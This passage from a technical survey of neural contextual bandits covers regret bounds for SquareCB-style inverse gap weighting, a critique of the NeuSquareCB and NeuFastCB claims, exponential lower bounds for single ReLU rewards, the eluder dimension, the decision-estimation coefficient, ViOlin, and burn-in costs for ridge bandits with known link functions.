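Most software for fitting networks is offline, meaning it takes a fixed dataset and returns a fitted model. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, proved that offline regression is enough for optimal regret if each round's contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Their algorithm also weights actions by inverse gaps, but it refits the model only at the start of each epoch, and the epochs get longer. It needs on the order of log T fits, or log log T if the learner knows T in advance. With epochs that double in length, a million rounds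 need about 20 fits. The distribution must stay fixed because an offline fit is accurate, on average, only for contexts like those in its training data.

### A case where optimism fails

Inverse gap weighting can do much better than optimism when the class F is large and has little structure. Suppose each of T rounds presents a new situation with two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 3/4, and the second always gives 1/2. The class F contains this true reward function and T alternatives. The i-th alternative equals the true function except in situation i, where it gives the second action a reward of 1.

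An optimistic learner picks the second action in every round, because when situation i arrives, nothing seen so far contradicts the i-th function, and a reward of 1 is still plausible. Its regret is T/4, or 250,000 over a million rounds. SquareCB's regret bound depends on log|F|, which is only about 14 here, and its regret is at most about 51,000 with probability 95%.

Optimism has an advantage when F is simple and the best action always beats the second best by a fixed gap, because its regret then grows only as log T. Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret in T for every class while depending on |F| only through its logarithm. They construct classes of at most √(2T) functions, with two actions, no noise and a gap of 1/4, on which any algorithm has expected regret of at least √T/16 for some function in the class.

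### What different reward classes cost

A bandit guarantee for a particular class of rewards requires only a bound on the regression regret. This table omits constants, and the last column also omits logarithms.

| Class containing the true reward | Regression regret | Bandit regret |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class F | log\|F\| | √(K·T·log\|F\|) |
| Linear with d features | d·log(T/d) | √(d·K·T) |
| Network with p bounded weights | p·log(ΛT) | √(p·K·T) |
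| Bounded RKHS norm | √T | √K·T^(3/4) |

The third row follows from the first. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1, and changing each weight by at most r changes the network's output by at most Λr. Then a grid on the weights with about (ΛT)^p networks includes one that is within 1/T of the true reward everywhere. Vovk's forecaster averages the predictions of a finite class F, with more weight on functions that have fitted well, and its regression regret is at most 2·log|F|. The grid's approximation error adds at most 2 over all T rounds, so running the forecaster on the grid gives regression regret of at most 2p·log(ΛT) + 2.

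This argument needs no kernel, no minimum width and no assumption about how far the weights move in training. Λ can grow exponentially with depth, but the regression regret depends on Λ only through its logarithm, so this growth multiplies the regression regret by only roughly the number of layers.

Consider a network with 20 inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units and an output clipped to [0, 1]. It has 420 weights, and Λ is at most 800. With four actions, the bound √(2·K·T·Reg_sq) falls below T after about 124,000 rounds and below 0.1·T, or an average regret of 0.1, after about 16 million. At the SupNN-UCB rate in 20 dimensions, it would take about 10⁴⁰ rounds to reach the same average, ignoring constants, though that rate covers a different class of rewards. If the contexts are drawn independently, the sample complexity is about K·p/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

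The last row of the table covers the same class of reward functions as the kernel analysis. For a reward with bounded norm, online gradient descent in the kernel's feature space has regression regret of order √T in any dimension. The bandit regret then grows as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. For SupNN-UCB in ten dimensions, it takes a million times as many. The lower bound for Matérn kernels, which suggested that SupNN-UCB's rate was close to optimal, does not contradict this result because it applies to learners that can pick any point in a continuous domain, whereas here the learner picks from K actions.

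Foster and Rakhlin prove that T^(3/4) is the optimal regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, for classes as rich as networks with bounded weight norms and no limit on the number of weights. This holds even with two actions.

### What the parameter count takes for granted

The √(p·K·T) bound requires some network in the class to match the true reward function exactly. If the closest network is within ε of the true function everywhere, a suitably chosen γ limits the extra regret to 5√K·ε per round, or 10ε with four actions. For kernel methods, the factor multiplying ε was about 500 in the earlier ten-dimensional example.

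Computation is a much bigger obstacle. In the example with 420 weights, the grid has more than 10^4,000 networks by the time the average regret bound reaches 0.1, so nobody can run the forecaster that achieves this bound. In practice, one would train a single network by gradient descent, and no general theorem guarantees that this finds a nearly optimal fit.

Evidence also suggests that no efficient method can work for every small network. Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2009 that, if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of many half-spaces, even from noiseless examples. Foster and Rakhlin cite this as a reason to avoid algorithms that rely on classification. But a small ReLU network with two hidden layers can represent such an intersection on binary inputs, so the result also limits regression with networks. The parameter count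 therefore gives the number of samples that suffice with unlimited computation.

### NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB

Deb and colleagues tried to get the √T rate with networks that can be trained in practice. Earlier results for wide networks trained by online gradient descent give regression regret of order √T, which implies bandit regret of order √K·T^(3/4). If the regression regret grew only as log T, SquareCB's regret would be of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the number of weights or the effective dimension.

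Gradient descent achieves logarithmic regret on losses that curve upwards in every direction, but a network's loss does not. Deb and colleagues replace this property with three conditions on the loss in each round:

- **Almost convexity:** the loss never falls more than a small amount below any of its tangent planes. In a network of width m, that amount is of order 1/√m.
- **Quadratic growth:** the loss exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser, for some constant μ.
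- **A unique minimiser:** only one setting of the weights minimises the loss.

Under these conditions, the regression regret is provably at most the sum of three terms: one of order log T, one that vanishes for wide networks, and twice the smallest total loss that any allowed network achieves in hindsight. Wide networks can fit any rewards on distinct contexts, so the last term is close to zero.

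The third condition fails for ordinary networks, because many settings of the weights fit a single reward exactly. Deb and colleagues therefore perturb the predictions by adding a small term, c·Σⱼ (θ − θ₀)ⱼ·sⱼ/m^(1/4), where each sⱼ is a random sign, and average the loss over about 8·log m independent draws of the signs. They argue that the averaged loss meets all three conditions, so its regression regret is of order log T. Using this regression method in SquareCB gives NeuSquareCB, which they claim has regret of order √(KT) up to logarithms.

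Their second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses FastCB, which Foster and Krishnamurthy introduced in 2021. FastCB works with losses, which are 1 minus the reward, and trains the model on a logarithmic loss. If ℓₐ is the predicted loss of action a, and b is the action with the lowest, it picks each other action with probability

ℓ_b / (K·ℓ_b + γ·(ℓₐ − ℓ_b))

FastCB explores less when the best action's predicted reward is close to 1. In the three-action example at γ = 50, it chooses action B with probability 0.051. If all three predictions rose by 0.29, taking A's to 0.99, that probability would fall to 0.002, whereas SquareCB would still choose B with probability 0.125. FastCB's regret is of order √(K·L*·Reg_KL) + K·Reg_KL, where L* is the total loss of the best policy and Reg_KL is the regression regret measured by logarithmic loss. When Reg_KL is logarithmic, the claimed bound for NeuFastCB is √(K·L*)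 + K, up to logarithms.

### Why the logarithmic claim can't hold

The coin-flip rewards from the first section show that the NeuSquareCB theorem is false as stated. Every learner has expected regret of T/4 on them, while the claimed bound with two actions is of order √(2T) up to logarithms. Deb and colleagues allow any reward function with values in [0, 1], so the only assumption that could exclude this case is that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix is positive. But if all 2T contexts are orthogonal, λ₀ stays above a positive constant as T grows. The bound also has no term for the number of coordinates that such contexts require, so no choice of constants keeps it above T/4 for large T.

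An example with noisy rewards shows which part of the proof is wrong. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the context, any prediction made in advance has an expected squared error of at least 1/4, so the expected total over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,500. A wide network fitted in hindsight can match every reward with zero total error, so the learner's expected regression regret against it is also at least 2,500. Yet Deb and colleagues conclude that the learner's total squared error, as well as its regret, is of order log T, which is about 9 here, ignoring constants.

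Noise alone would not rule out a √(KT) bandit bound, because SquareCB only needs to predict rewards nearly as well as the true mean reward does, and the same noise causes errors in those predictions too. The difficulty in the proof comes from comparing the learner with a network that fits the noise.

The error comes from the three conditions, which are too strong to hold at the same time. Suppose each round's loss has a unique minimiser, and one network fits the rewards in all rounds perfectly. That network must then be the unique minimiser of the first round's loss, so a single observation would determine the whole reward function, including rewards that are independent coin flips.

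The random signs don't produce a unique minimiser, because each draw adds curvature in only one direction of weight space. For a network a million units wide, the proof uses about 110 draws, while the network has many millions of weights. The curvature lemma shows that any one direction, fixed in advance, probably has enough curvature, but a unique minimiser requires enough in all directions at once, which 110 draws cannot provide.

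Averaging over infinitely many draws would give the loss upward curvature in every direction, but only of order 1/√m. Quadratic growth around the unique minimiser would then hold only with a μ that shrinks at the same rate, not with a constant μ. Deb and colleagues point out that relying on such weak curvature multiplies the log T bound by √m, which makes the bound useless at the widths the proof requires.

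These tests don't contradict the older √K·T^(3/4) bound, because its constant depends on how far the weights must move to represent the reward. For coin flips, that distance grows as √T, so the bound on regression regret grows linearly with T and gives no useful guarantee.

### The experiments with adversarial ordering

Deb and colleagues ran both algorithms on the adversarially ordered datasets described earlier, without the perturbation or very wide networks. The networks had 100 hidden ReLU units, although the theory assumes a smooth activation. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six datasets, ahead of NeuralUCB, NeuralTS, EE-Net and ε-greedy.

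These tasks suit FastCB particularly well because the reward was 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, so the best policy makes no mistakes and L* is zero. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS also used the diagonal shortcut, which can raise their regret. The results are still good evidence that inverse gap weighting works with ordinary networks, but they provide little evidence about the √(KT) bound.

### When there are many actions

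SquareCB's regret grows as √K, and no reduction that works with every regression method can avoid this. Foster and Rakhlin note that when the actions have no useful descriptions and the learner has to estimate K separate averages, the regression regret can be as low as log K, but the best possible bandit regret is still of order √(KT). Particular classes allow better bounds. For linear rewards, Chu and colleagues' bound depends on K only through a logarithm, though earlier work by Abernethy and colleagues suggests that no efficient general reduction can match this.

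A learner can handle more actions if the reward is linear in the action, even if it depends on the situation in a complicated way. Suppose each action is a vector a of length at most 1 with D coordinates, and the mean reward is g(z)·a, where z describes the situation and g is a network with D outputs. A variant of SquareCB usually plays the unit vector in the direction of the predicted g(z), but with a small probability it plays a random coordinate vector with a random sign. It explores more when the predicted g(z) is short, since the choice of action then matters less. The main term of its regret bound is 18√(D·T·Reg_sq), with D in place of K, even though the learner has infinitely many actions.

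This variant needs the action set to be the whole unit ball, but a shop's catalogue is a finite, irregular set of vectors. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) develops algorithms for such sets, again assuming that the reward is linear in the action's features. The algorithms explore a small group of actions whose features span those of the rest. Given a fast way to find the highest-scoring action, neither the regret guarantee nor the computation depends on the number of actions. The experiments included datasets with millions of actions.

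Without linear structure, Zhu compares the learner with the best policy that spreads its choices over at least some fixed fraction of the action set, a weaker benchmark than the single best action. If that fraction is 1%, the benchmark is the average reward of the top 1% of actions, and 100 replaces K in the regret bound. This also works for continuous action sets, and the benchmark is close to the best action's reward when good actions have many good neighbours. But if the high rewards occupy only a tiny part of the action set, the learner can meet this benchmark without finding them. With continuous actions, even a single ReLU unit can produce such a reward, and finding its peak can take exponentially many samples.

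## Why a single ReLU unit can need exponentially many samples

SquareCB's regret bound grows with the number of actions, so for most rewards it gives no guarantee when the learner can choose any point in a continuous set. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning in this setting. Their counterexample is a network with a single ReLU unit. Even a learner that knows the form of the reward and sees it without noise needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

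### A small peak on a flat sphere

Each action is a unit vector a with d coordinates, which also serves as its own context. The reward is

h(a) = ReLU(θ·a − 0.9)

for an unknown unit vector θ. The best action is a = θ, with a reward of 0.1. Every action more than 26° away from θ has a reward of exactly zero, so positive rewards occur only on a small cap around θ. In high dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to θ, and the cap covers almost none of the sphere. This table gives the share of actions with a positive reward, for the offset of 0.9 and for some smaller ones:

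| Offset | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁸ |

In ten dimensions, with an offset of 0.9, about one action in 12,500 has a positive reward. In a hundred dimensions, with the same offset, the fraction falls to about one in 10³⁷.

No search strategy can do much better than random guessing. Suppose θ is a uniformly random direction. As long as every reward has been zero, the learner knows only that θ is not close to any action it has tried, so it can't use any other information about θ to choose its next action. The chance that at least one of its first N actions lands in the cap is therefore at most N times the cap's share of the sphere. To have a 50% chance of getting a positive reward, the learner needs at least 6,250 actions when d = 10 and 5.7 × 10³⁶ when d = 100. Until it gets one, it loses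 0.1 in reward every round. Noise in the rewards only makes the search harder.

The learner uses nearly all its samples searching for the cap. Once it has found the cap, each action there gives a linear equation, θ·a = r + 0.9, if rewards are noiseless, and d independent equations determine θ.

### How the cost depends on the height of the peak

If the offset is 1 − ε, the peak has height ε, and the cap shrinks as ε does. Dong and colleagues use a packing argument to show how many samples are needed. They choose many candidates for θ whose caps don't overlap, so each action can test at most one candidate. A learner facing N equally likely candidates then needs about N/2 actions for an even chance of finding the right cap.

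The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many candidates fit on the sphere. Dong and colleagues place them ε apart, which leaves room for about ε^(−(d−1)), and state that the sample complexity is at least of order ε^(−(d−2)). But this spacing is too small. Because ‖θ − a‖² = 2 − 2θ·a, the condition θ·a > 1 − ε means that a lies in a cap of radius √(2ε) around θ. At ε = 0.01 the radius is 0.14, so two caps with centres 0.01 apart overlap almost completely. For the caps to be separate, their centres must be at least about 2√(2ε) apart, so only about ε^(−(d−1)/2) fit, up to a factor that depends on d.

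This smaller number is the right order for noiseless rewards. A learner can try every point in a grid that has at least one action in every possible cap, then solve for θ, and such a grid has about this many points. The exponent d − 2 therefore can't be correct for d > 3. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) repeats that exponent, but two of its results imply a noiseless algorithm that needs only about ε^(−3d/4) samples, which is fewer when d > 8.

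Under the corrected bound, halving the height of the peak in ten dimensions multiplies the number of samples needed by about 23, rather than the 256 implied by the published exponent. The bound is still exponential in d. An adversary who knows T can choose a peak just small enough for the learner to miss, which gives a lower bound on regret of order T^((d−3)/(d−1)), or about T^0.98 for d = 100.

### Easy to predict, hard to maximise

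The same function is easy to learn in the supervised setting. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere in ten dimensions, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶. If the input distribution puts more weight on the cap, the training data contain positive rewards, which reveal θ. In both cases the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d.

Prediction remains easy even when an adversary picks the inputs. The function has d unknown weights, so the grid argument from the previous section bounds the regression regret by about d·log T. When each round offers only a few actions, SquareCB turns this bound into low bandit regret.

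A learner with a continuous set of actions has to find the informative ones itself. A model that predicts zero everywhere can exactly match the reward of every action tried so far and be wrong only on the cap. Low error on the learner's own data is therefore no evidence that the learner has found the best action.

### The eluder dimension

Analyses of optimism often use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Take a class of reward functions and a scale ε. An action a is ε-independent of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if two functions f and f′ in the class satisfy

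√(Σ (f(aᵢ) − f′(aᵢ))²) ≤ ε but |f(a) − f′(a)| > ε

The two functions nearly agree on every action the learner has tried but differ at a. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is ε-independent of those before it. The usual definition takes the largest such length over all scales of at least ε. When the eluder dimension is small, an optimistic learner soon runs out of actions whose rewards could differ much from its predictions.

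For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε). If the reward is an increasing function of θ·a with slope between μ and L, the upper bound grows by a factor of about (L/μ)². The ReLU has slope zero on half of its inputs, so μ = 0 and this bound is infinite. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the dimension is exponential in d in this case, with a lower bound of (R/(4ε))^(d/2), where R limits the combined size of the weights and the offset.

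The proof uses a list of unit vectors, none of which lies in another's cap. For each vector u, compare the function that peaks at u with the zero function. The two differ by ε at u and agree on every other vector in the list, so each vector is independent of the rest. Once no more vectors can be added, the caps must cover the sphere. In ten dimensions with an offset of 0.9, the list therefore has at least 12,500 vectors. Li and colleagues use the correct radius, √(2ε), but for small ε the argument gives an exponent of (d−1)/2, because the sphere has only d−1 dimensions. Dong and colleagues independently state a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−1)), with the same spacing error as before.

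A large eluder dimension does not by itself make a problem hard. In the previous section's example of T situations with two actions each, the eluder dimension is at least T, but SquareCB has low regret. Brukhim and colleagues give another example, with actions on a circle. Their functions are linear near the best action but take arbitrary values of ±ε at N points far from it. The eluder dimension is at least N, yet they prove a regret bound independent of N for a least-squares algorithm. Showing that every algorithm must fail requires either a direct argument, like the one about random θ, or a measure other than the eluder dimension.

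### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues define such a measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, as the value of a game. The learner starts with a guess M̄ for the true model and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An opponent then chooses the true model M from the class to maximise

(expected regret of p under M) − γ · (expected squared Hellinger distance between the rewards under M and M̄)

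The squared Hellinger distance measures how easily one can distinguish two distributions from a sample. The coefficient is the value of the game when the learner plays optimally against the opponent, for the worst guess M̄. It is large if some model gives the learner's actions high regret while producing almost the same rewards as the guess. The parameter γ sets how much regret the learner will accept to gain information.

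With K unrelated actions, the coefficient is about K/γ, and inverse gap weighting achieves this order. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, for some model in the class, regret of at least about

min(coefficient · T, γ)

for any γ above roughly √T. This omits logarithms and uses a local version of the coefficient, which allows only models whose best reward is not much higher than the guess's. They also give an algorithm that plays the game's solution in each round, using an updated guess. Its regret is close to the lower bound if the class is easy to estimate.

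For the ReLU example, let the guess be a reward of zero everywhere, and suppose that observed rewards are +1 or −1 with mean h(a). The squared Hellinger distance is then at most about 0.0025 inside the cap and zero outside. Whatever distribution the learner chooses, its probability of hitting the cap, averaged over all θ, equals the cap's share of the sphere. In ten dimensions the coefficient is therefore at least about

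0.1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷ · γ

which stays above 0.05 until γ reaches about 250,000. In a hundred dimensions it stays above 0.05 until γ is about 2 × 10³⁸.

For d ≥ 16, Foster and colleagues' general result for ReLU rewards bounds the coefficient below by the smaller of e^(d/8)/(24γ) and 1/8. Setting γ = T shows that regret grows linearly until T is exponential in d. The constant in the exponent is conservative, since e^(d/8) is only about 270,000 when d = 100.

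### Why optimism fails even when the reward is linear

If the true reward may have a hidden peak, any algorithm that is sure to find it must search for a very long time. An optimistic learner carries out this search even when there is no peak. Dong and colleagues show this with the class

h(a) = (θ₁·a)/64 + α · ReLU(θ₂·a − 31/32)

where α is between 0 and 1. A small two-layer network can represent every function in it. Suppose that α = 0, so the true reward is linear and its maximum is 1/64, at a = θ₁. A learner that knew the reward was linear could find θ₁ from d noiseless observations.

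The optimistic learner must allow for α = 1. At any direction θ₂ where the linear part is positive, an undiscovered peak would raise the reward above 1/32, which is twice the best actual reward. The learner can rule out a peak of full height at θ₂ only by trying an action within 1/4 of θ₂. While any such peak remains possible, the learner never repeats an action, because every action it has tried has a known reward of at most 1/64.

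Each test rules out only the peaks in a small cap of the sphere. To cover the half of the sphere where the linear part is positive, the learner needs at least a million tests in ten dimensions and about 10⁶¹ in a hundred. It may play an action very close to θ₁ early on, but it then tries other actions in search of a higher reward.

Dong and colleagues' proof applies the 1/32 bound to the whole sphere, though the bound can fail where the linear part is negative. Restricting the argument to the half where the linear part is nonnegative weakens the result by only a factor of two. The result applies to the tightest possible confidence bounds, so better statistics wouldn't help.

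Foster and colleagues suggest why confidence bounds may be unsuitable here. The decision-estimation coefficient penalizes the learner for errors on the actions it is about to take, while UCB explores according to uncertainty given past data. They say it isn't yet clear whether this difference is fundamental.

### Settling for a local maximum

Dong and colleagues propose a weaker goal, which is to find an action that no small change can improve by much. They call an action an approximate local maximum if the reward's slope there is at most ε in every direction and its upward curvature is at most of order √ε. The local regret compares the learner with the worst such action:

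Local regret(T) = the sum over t = 1, …, T of (lowest reward at any approximate local maximum) − h(aₜ)

Their algorithm, ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner), has no exploration bonus. Each round has four steps:

1. An online regression method produces a distribution over reward models from the data so far.
2. The learner takes the action aₜ with the highest average predicted reward.
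3. It measures the true reward at aₜ and at the previous action, as well as the slope and curvature at the previous action along random directions. It estimates these from the rewards of a few extra actions very close to the previous one.
4. It updates the regression method on its errors in predicting all four quantities.

Getting the slope and curvature right keeps the learner from getting stuck. If the previous action was not a local maximum, the true reward increases in some direction, and a model with the right slope and curvature predicts this increase. The action with the highest predicted reward then has a higher predicted reward than the previous action. If the prediction at the new action is also accurate, the true reward has increased. Each such step increases the true reward by at least order ε², minus the model's errors, and the regression guarantee limits the total of those errors.

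One random direction per round is enough in any dimension. The learner only needs to know the size of the error in the predicted slope, and the squared error along a random Gaussian direction equals, on average, the full squared error.

The regret bound is of order √(T·ℛ)/ε², where ℛ is the sequential Rademacher complexity of the prediction task, a measure of how well the class can fit random signs when an adversary picks each input after seeing the earlier signs. For two-layer networks with smooth activations and bounded weights, ℛ grows only as √T, up to logarithms, even though the eluder dimension can be exponential. The bound on local regret is then of order T^(3/4)/ε² and depends only logarithmically on the dimension. By a related theorem, about ε⁻⁸ rounds are enough to reach an approximate local maximum at least once with probability 1/2. For ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constants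 and logarithms.

This guarantee is consistent with the lower bound. Smoothing the ReLU's kink slightly makes the theorem apply, but almost every action still has zero reward, slope and curvature. These actions all count as local maxima, so a learner that never finds the peak has no local regret. The guarantee is more useful when the reward has no large flat regions or poor local maxima.

### When a local maximum is also global

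If the reward is concave in the action, every local maximum is global. A two-layer network is concave in the action if all its output weights are negative and its activation function is convex and increasing. For this case, Dong and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(7/8) on ordinary regret over T rounds. At this rate, halving the average regret takes 256 times as many rounds.

For linear rewards with a finite set Θ of candidates for θ, ViOlin's regret is of order T^(15/16)·(log|Θ|)^(1/16). This rate doesn't depend on the dimension d, but halving the average regret takes about 65,000 times as many rounds. The usual d√T bound is much better unless d is very large.

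Foster and colleagues point out that changing the sign of the ReLU makes its bandit problem tractable. The reward becomes −ReLU(θ·a − b), which is concave. An earlier result by Lattimore for concave bandits, which allows noisy rewards, implies regret of order d^2.5·√T up to logarithmic factors when actions come from the unit ball.

ViOlin does not tolerate noisy rewards, because it estimates a slope by dividing the difference between two rewards by a tiny step. If the step is 0.001 and the noise in each reward has standard deviation 0.1, the error in the slope is about 140. The error in the curvature estimate is even larger, because that estimate divides by the product of two small steps.

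Averaging many samples would reduce the noise, but no algorithm can keep the dimension-free guarantee when rewards are noisy. Dong and colleagues prove this for a linear reward where θ is one of the d coordinate vectors and the noise is standard normal. One action with d different coordinates would reveal θ without noise, but with noise any algorithm needs on the order of d samples to find even a local maximum. The squares of an action's coordinates add up to 1, so the average squared signal about each candidate θ is 1/d.

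### Which problems the lower bound covers

The exponential lower bound holds only if the learner can choose from a continuous set of actions, or from a finite set fine enough to have actions in exponentially many separate caps. The offset inside the unit must also stay well above zero as the dimension d grows. In a hundred dimensions, an offset of 0.5 leaves one action in 20 million with a positive reward, but an offset of 0.1 leaves about one in six.

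Without an offset, half of all actions have a positive reward, so the learner finds one almost immediately. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves regret of order √T for one-layer ReLU networks without an offset.

The exponential bound also requires the flat region to be exactly flat, or nearly so. If a single unit has a small positive slope where the ReLU is zero, as a "leaky" ReLU does, each reward carries some information about θ. The eluder dimension is then polynomial in d for any fixed slope. But in a network with several leaky units, the slopes can cancel to reproduce an ordinary ReLU, and the exponential bound applies again.

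A bounded RKHS norm gives sublinear regret over continuous actions, but in the worst case the number of rounds needed to reach a small average regret still grows exponentially with the dimension.

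## Networks of known form: when polynomial guarantees return

A hidden peak takes exponentially many samples to find because almost every action has a reward of exactly zero. If the reward instead varies at least slightly over the whole sphere, every sample gives some information about the hidden weights. A learner that knows the form of the network can then find the best action using a number of samples polynomial in the dimension d. The polynomial can have a high degree, though, and an optimistic algorithm can need about d times as many samples as the best algorithm.

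### One unit with a known link

*Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards of the form f(θ·a), where the action a is any vector of length at most 1, θ is an unknown unit vector, and the learner knows the link function f. This is a single-index reward, or a network with one unit. The link satisfies f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, has absolute value at most 1, and is increasing, so the best action is θ. A symmetric link that increases from 0 to 1 is also allowed. The noise is standard normal, so its standard deviation is as large as the best reward.

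For the linear link f(x) = x, the best possible regret is of order d√T. For the cubic link f(x) = x³, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that it is of order

min(T, d³ + d√T)

up to logarithms. The term d³ is the burn-in cost, which the learner pays before it has any action well correlated with θ. For d = 100 it is about 10⁶, and d√T doesn't catch up until T is about 10⁸. The regret therefore grows by nearly 1 per round for about a million rounds, then stays almost flat, and only follows the familiar √T curve after about 100 million.

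If only the final choice matters, a learner needs about d³ + d²/ε samples to find a vector whose inner product with θ is at least 1 − ε. With d = 100, it takes about a million samples to reach an inner product of 1/2, and about another million to reach 0.99.

### Why the first good action is expensive

A random unit vector has an inner product of about 1/√d with θ. For d = 100 that is 0.1, so the cubic reward is 0.001. Detecting a mean of 0.001 in noise with standard deviation 1 takes about a million samples.

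The same reasoning extends to other links by comparing the information the learner has with the information it needs. Let x be the inner product of its current action with θ. Only about exp(−dx²/2) of all directions have an inner product of x or more with θ, so finding one reliably requires about dx²/2 nats of information. One reward with mean f(x) provides at most f(x)²/2 nats. So x² can grow by at most about f(x)²/d per round, and reaching x = 1/2 takes at least about

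d · ∫ d(x²)/f(x)², from x = 1/√d to x = 1/2

rounds. For the cubic link this equals d·(d² − 16)/2, or about 500,000 when d = 100. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 accounts for 94% of it, because the rewards become much more informative as x grows.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, with unspecified constants and a slightly higher starting point for the integral. Their proof uses χ²-informativity, a quantity related to mutual information, the usual measure of information. With mutual information, the bound on the probability that the learner gets lucky is small in one round but adds up over many rounds. With χ²-informativity, the bound is exponentially small.

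### Finding it, then treating the problem as linear

The burn-in algorithm collects orthogonal directions v₁, v₂, …, each with an inner product of at least 1/√d with θ. The sum of m such directions, rescaled to length 1, has an inner product of at least √(m/d) with θ, so d/4 directions are enough to reach 1/2. A constant fraction of random directions qualify, so the learner draws candidates at random and tests each one.

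With the cubic link, testing a candidate on its own takes about d³ samples, so d/4 such tests would take about d⁴. After the first few directions, the algorithm therefore tests a candidate v by adding it to the combination of directions found so far. The learner plays one mixture of this combined direction with v and another with −v. If the combined direction has inner product x with θ, the two mean rewards differ by about f′(x)/√d, up to a constant. For the cubic link f′(x) is 3x², so the test takes about d/x⁴ samples. After i directions x is √(i/d), so the test takes about d³/i² samples, and the total over all tests is of order d³. For d = 100, the first test takes about a million samples and the 25th about 1,600, ignoring constants.

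If f is steeper at some smaller inner product, the learner shrinks the current direction and runs the test there. The general upper bound is d² times the integral of d(x²)/s(x)², where s(x) is roughly the steepest slope of f between 1/√d and x. For f(x) = xᵖ with p ≥ 2, the upper and lower bounds are both of order dᵖ, up to logarithmic factors. For the linear link, the integral in the lower bound gives only d, but a separate argument shows that the correct order is d². Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that the slope-based upper bound is essentially right in general.

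The second phase starts once the learner has an action a₀ with θ·a₀ ≥ 1/2. It assumes that the slope of f stays between two positive constants when the inner product is between 1/3 and 1. The learner takes small steps from a₀ along each coordinate axis and fits θ by least squares. After m samples it has about m/d per coordinate, so the squared error is about d/m in each coordinate and d²/m in total. For two unit vectors, the inner product is 1 minus half the squared distance between them. If the learner explores for d√T rounds and then always plays its estimate, the regret is of order d√T, with d√T from exploration and T·d²/(d√T) = d√T from the remaining rounds.

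The flat stretch in the regret curve disappears if θ can have any length r up to 1. For the cubic link, the best reward is then r³. The burn-in regret is about d³/r³, and the total regret can't exceed T·r³. The worst case is the r that makes these two equal, r⁶ = d³/T, which gives regret of order √(d³T). For d = 100 and T = 10⁸, this is 10⁷, compared with 2 × 10⁶ when r = 1.

### Where optimism and regression oracles fall short

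Eluder-UCB applies optimism to nonlinear rewards. Its confidence set contains every unit vector θ′ whose predictions on past actions are close enough to those of the least-squares fit. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the algorithm can need at least about d/f(1/√d)² samples before it makes any real progress, which is d⁴ for the cubic link.

Optimism gives the learner no reason to prefer one remaining candidate over another, because playing any of them as an action has an optimistic reward of f(1) = 1. Suppose the actions so far have inner products of about 1/√d with both the fitted vector and some candidate θ′. The two vectors' cubic predictions then differ by about d^(−3/2) per action, or d⁻³ when squared. The confidence set allows a total squared difference of order d, so the learner can't rule out such candidates for about d⁴ rounds.

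The theorem assumes that the algorithm breaks these ties unfavourably. Breaking them at random would probably do no better, because the choices would hardly depend on the rewards, and a learner that fixes all its actions in advance also needs about d⁴ samples.

A similar bound applies to algorithms that receive only the output of a regression method and rely only on its error guarantee, as SquareCB does. In this problem the guarantee is a total squared error of order d. A method that predicts zero for every action has a squared error of only about d⁻³ per round, so it meets this guarantee for about d⁴ rounds, but its output contains no information about θ. A particular regression method could still work well, but proving this would require more than its error bound.

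| Approach, cubic link | Samples to reach inner product 1/2 | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Building up directions adaptively | d³ | 10⁶ |
| Actions fixed in advance | at least d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Eluder-UCB, unfavourable ties | at least d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Any regression method with total squared error of order d | at least d⁴ | 10⁸ |

Having fewer actions doesn't necessarily shorten the burn-in. Rajaraman and colleagues construct finite sets of at least about dᵖ actions on which the burn-in is still of order dᵖ for the link xᵖ. Their algorithm also needs to play combinations of earlier actions, which a finite set may not include.

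### Networks with polynomial activations

Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the case of several units, where no single inner product measures the learner's progress. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Gradient-based Algorithms for Non-concave Bandit Optimization*, solve it for some polynomial rewards. They consider

h(a) = λ₁(v₁·a)ᵖ + … + λₖ(vₖ·a)ᵖ

which is a network with k hidden units and activation uᵖ. The weight vectors vⱼ are orthogonal and have length 1, and λ₁ is positive and larger than every other |λⱼ|. The best action is v₁.

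For p = 2 the reward is aᵀMa, where M is a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ. Huang and colleagues find v₁ with a noisy version of the power method, a standard way to compute a leading eigenvector:

1. Start from a random unit vector a.
2. Play (a + z)/2 for many small random vectors z, and average z times the observed reward.
3. Rescale this average to length 1, use it as the new a, and go back to step 2.

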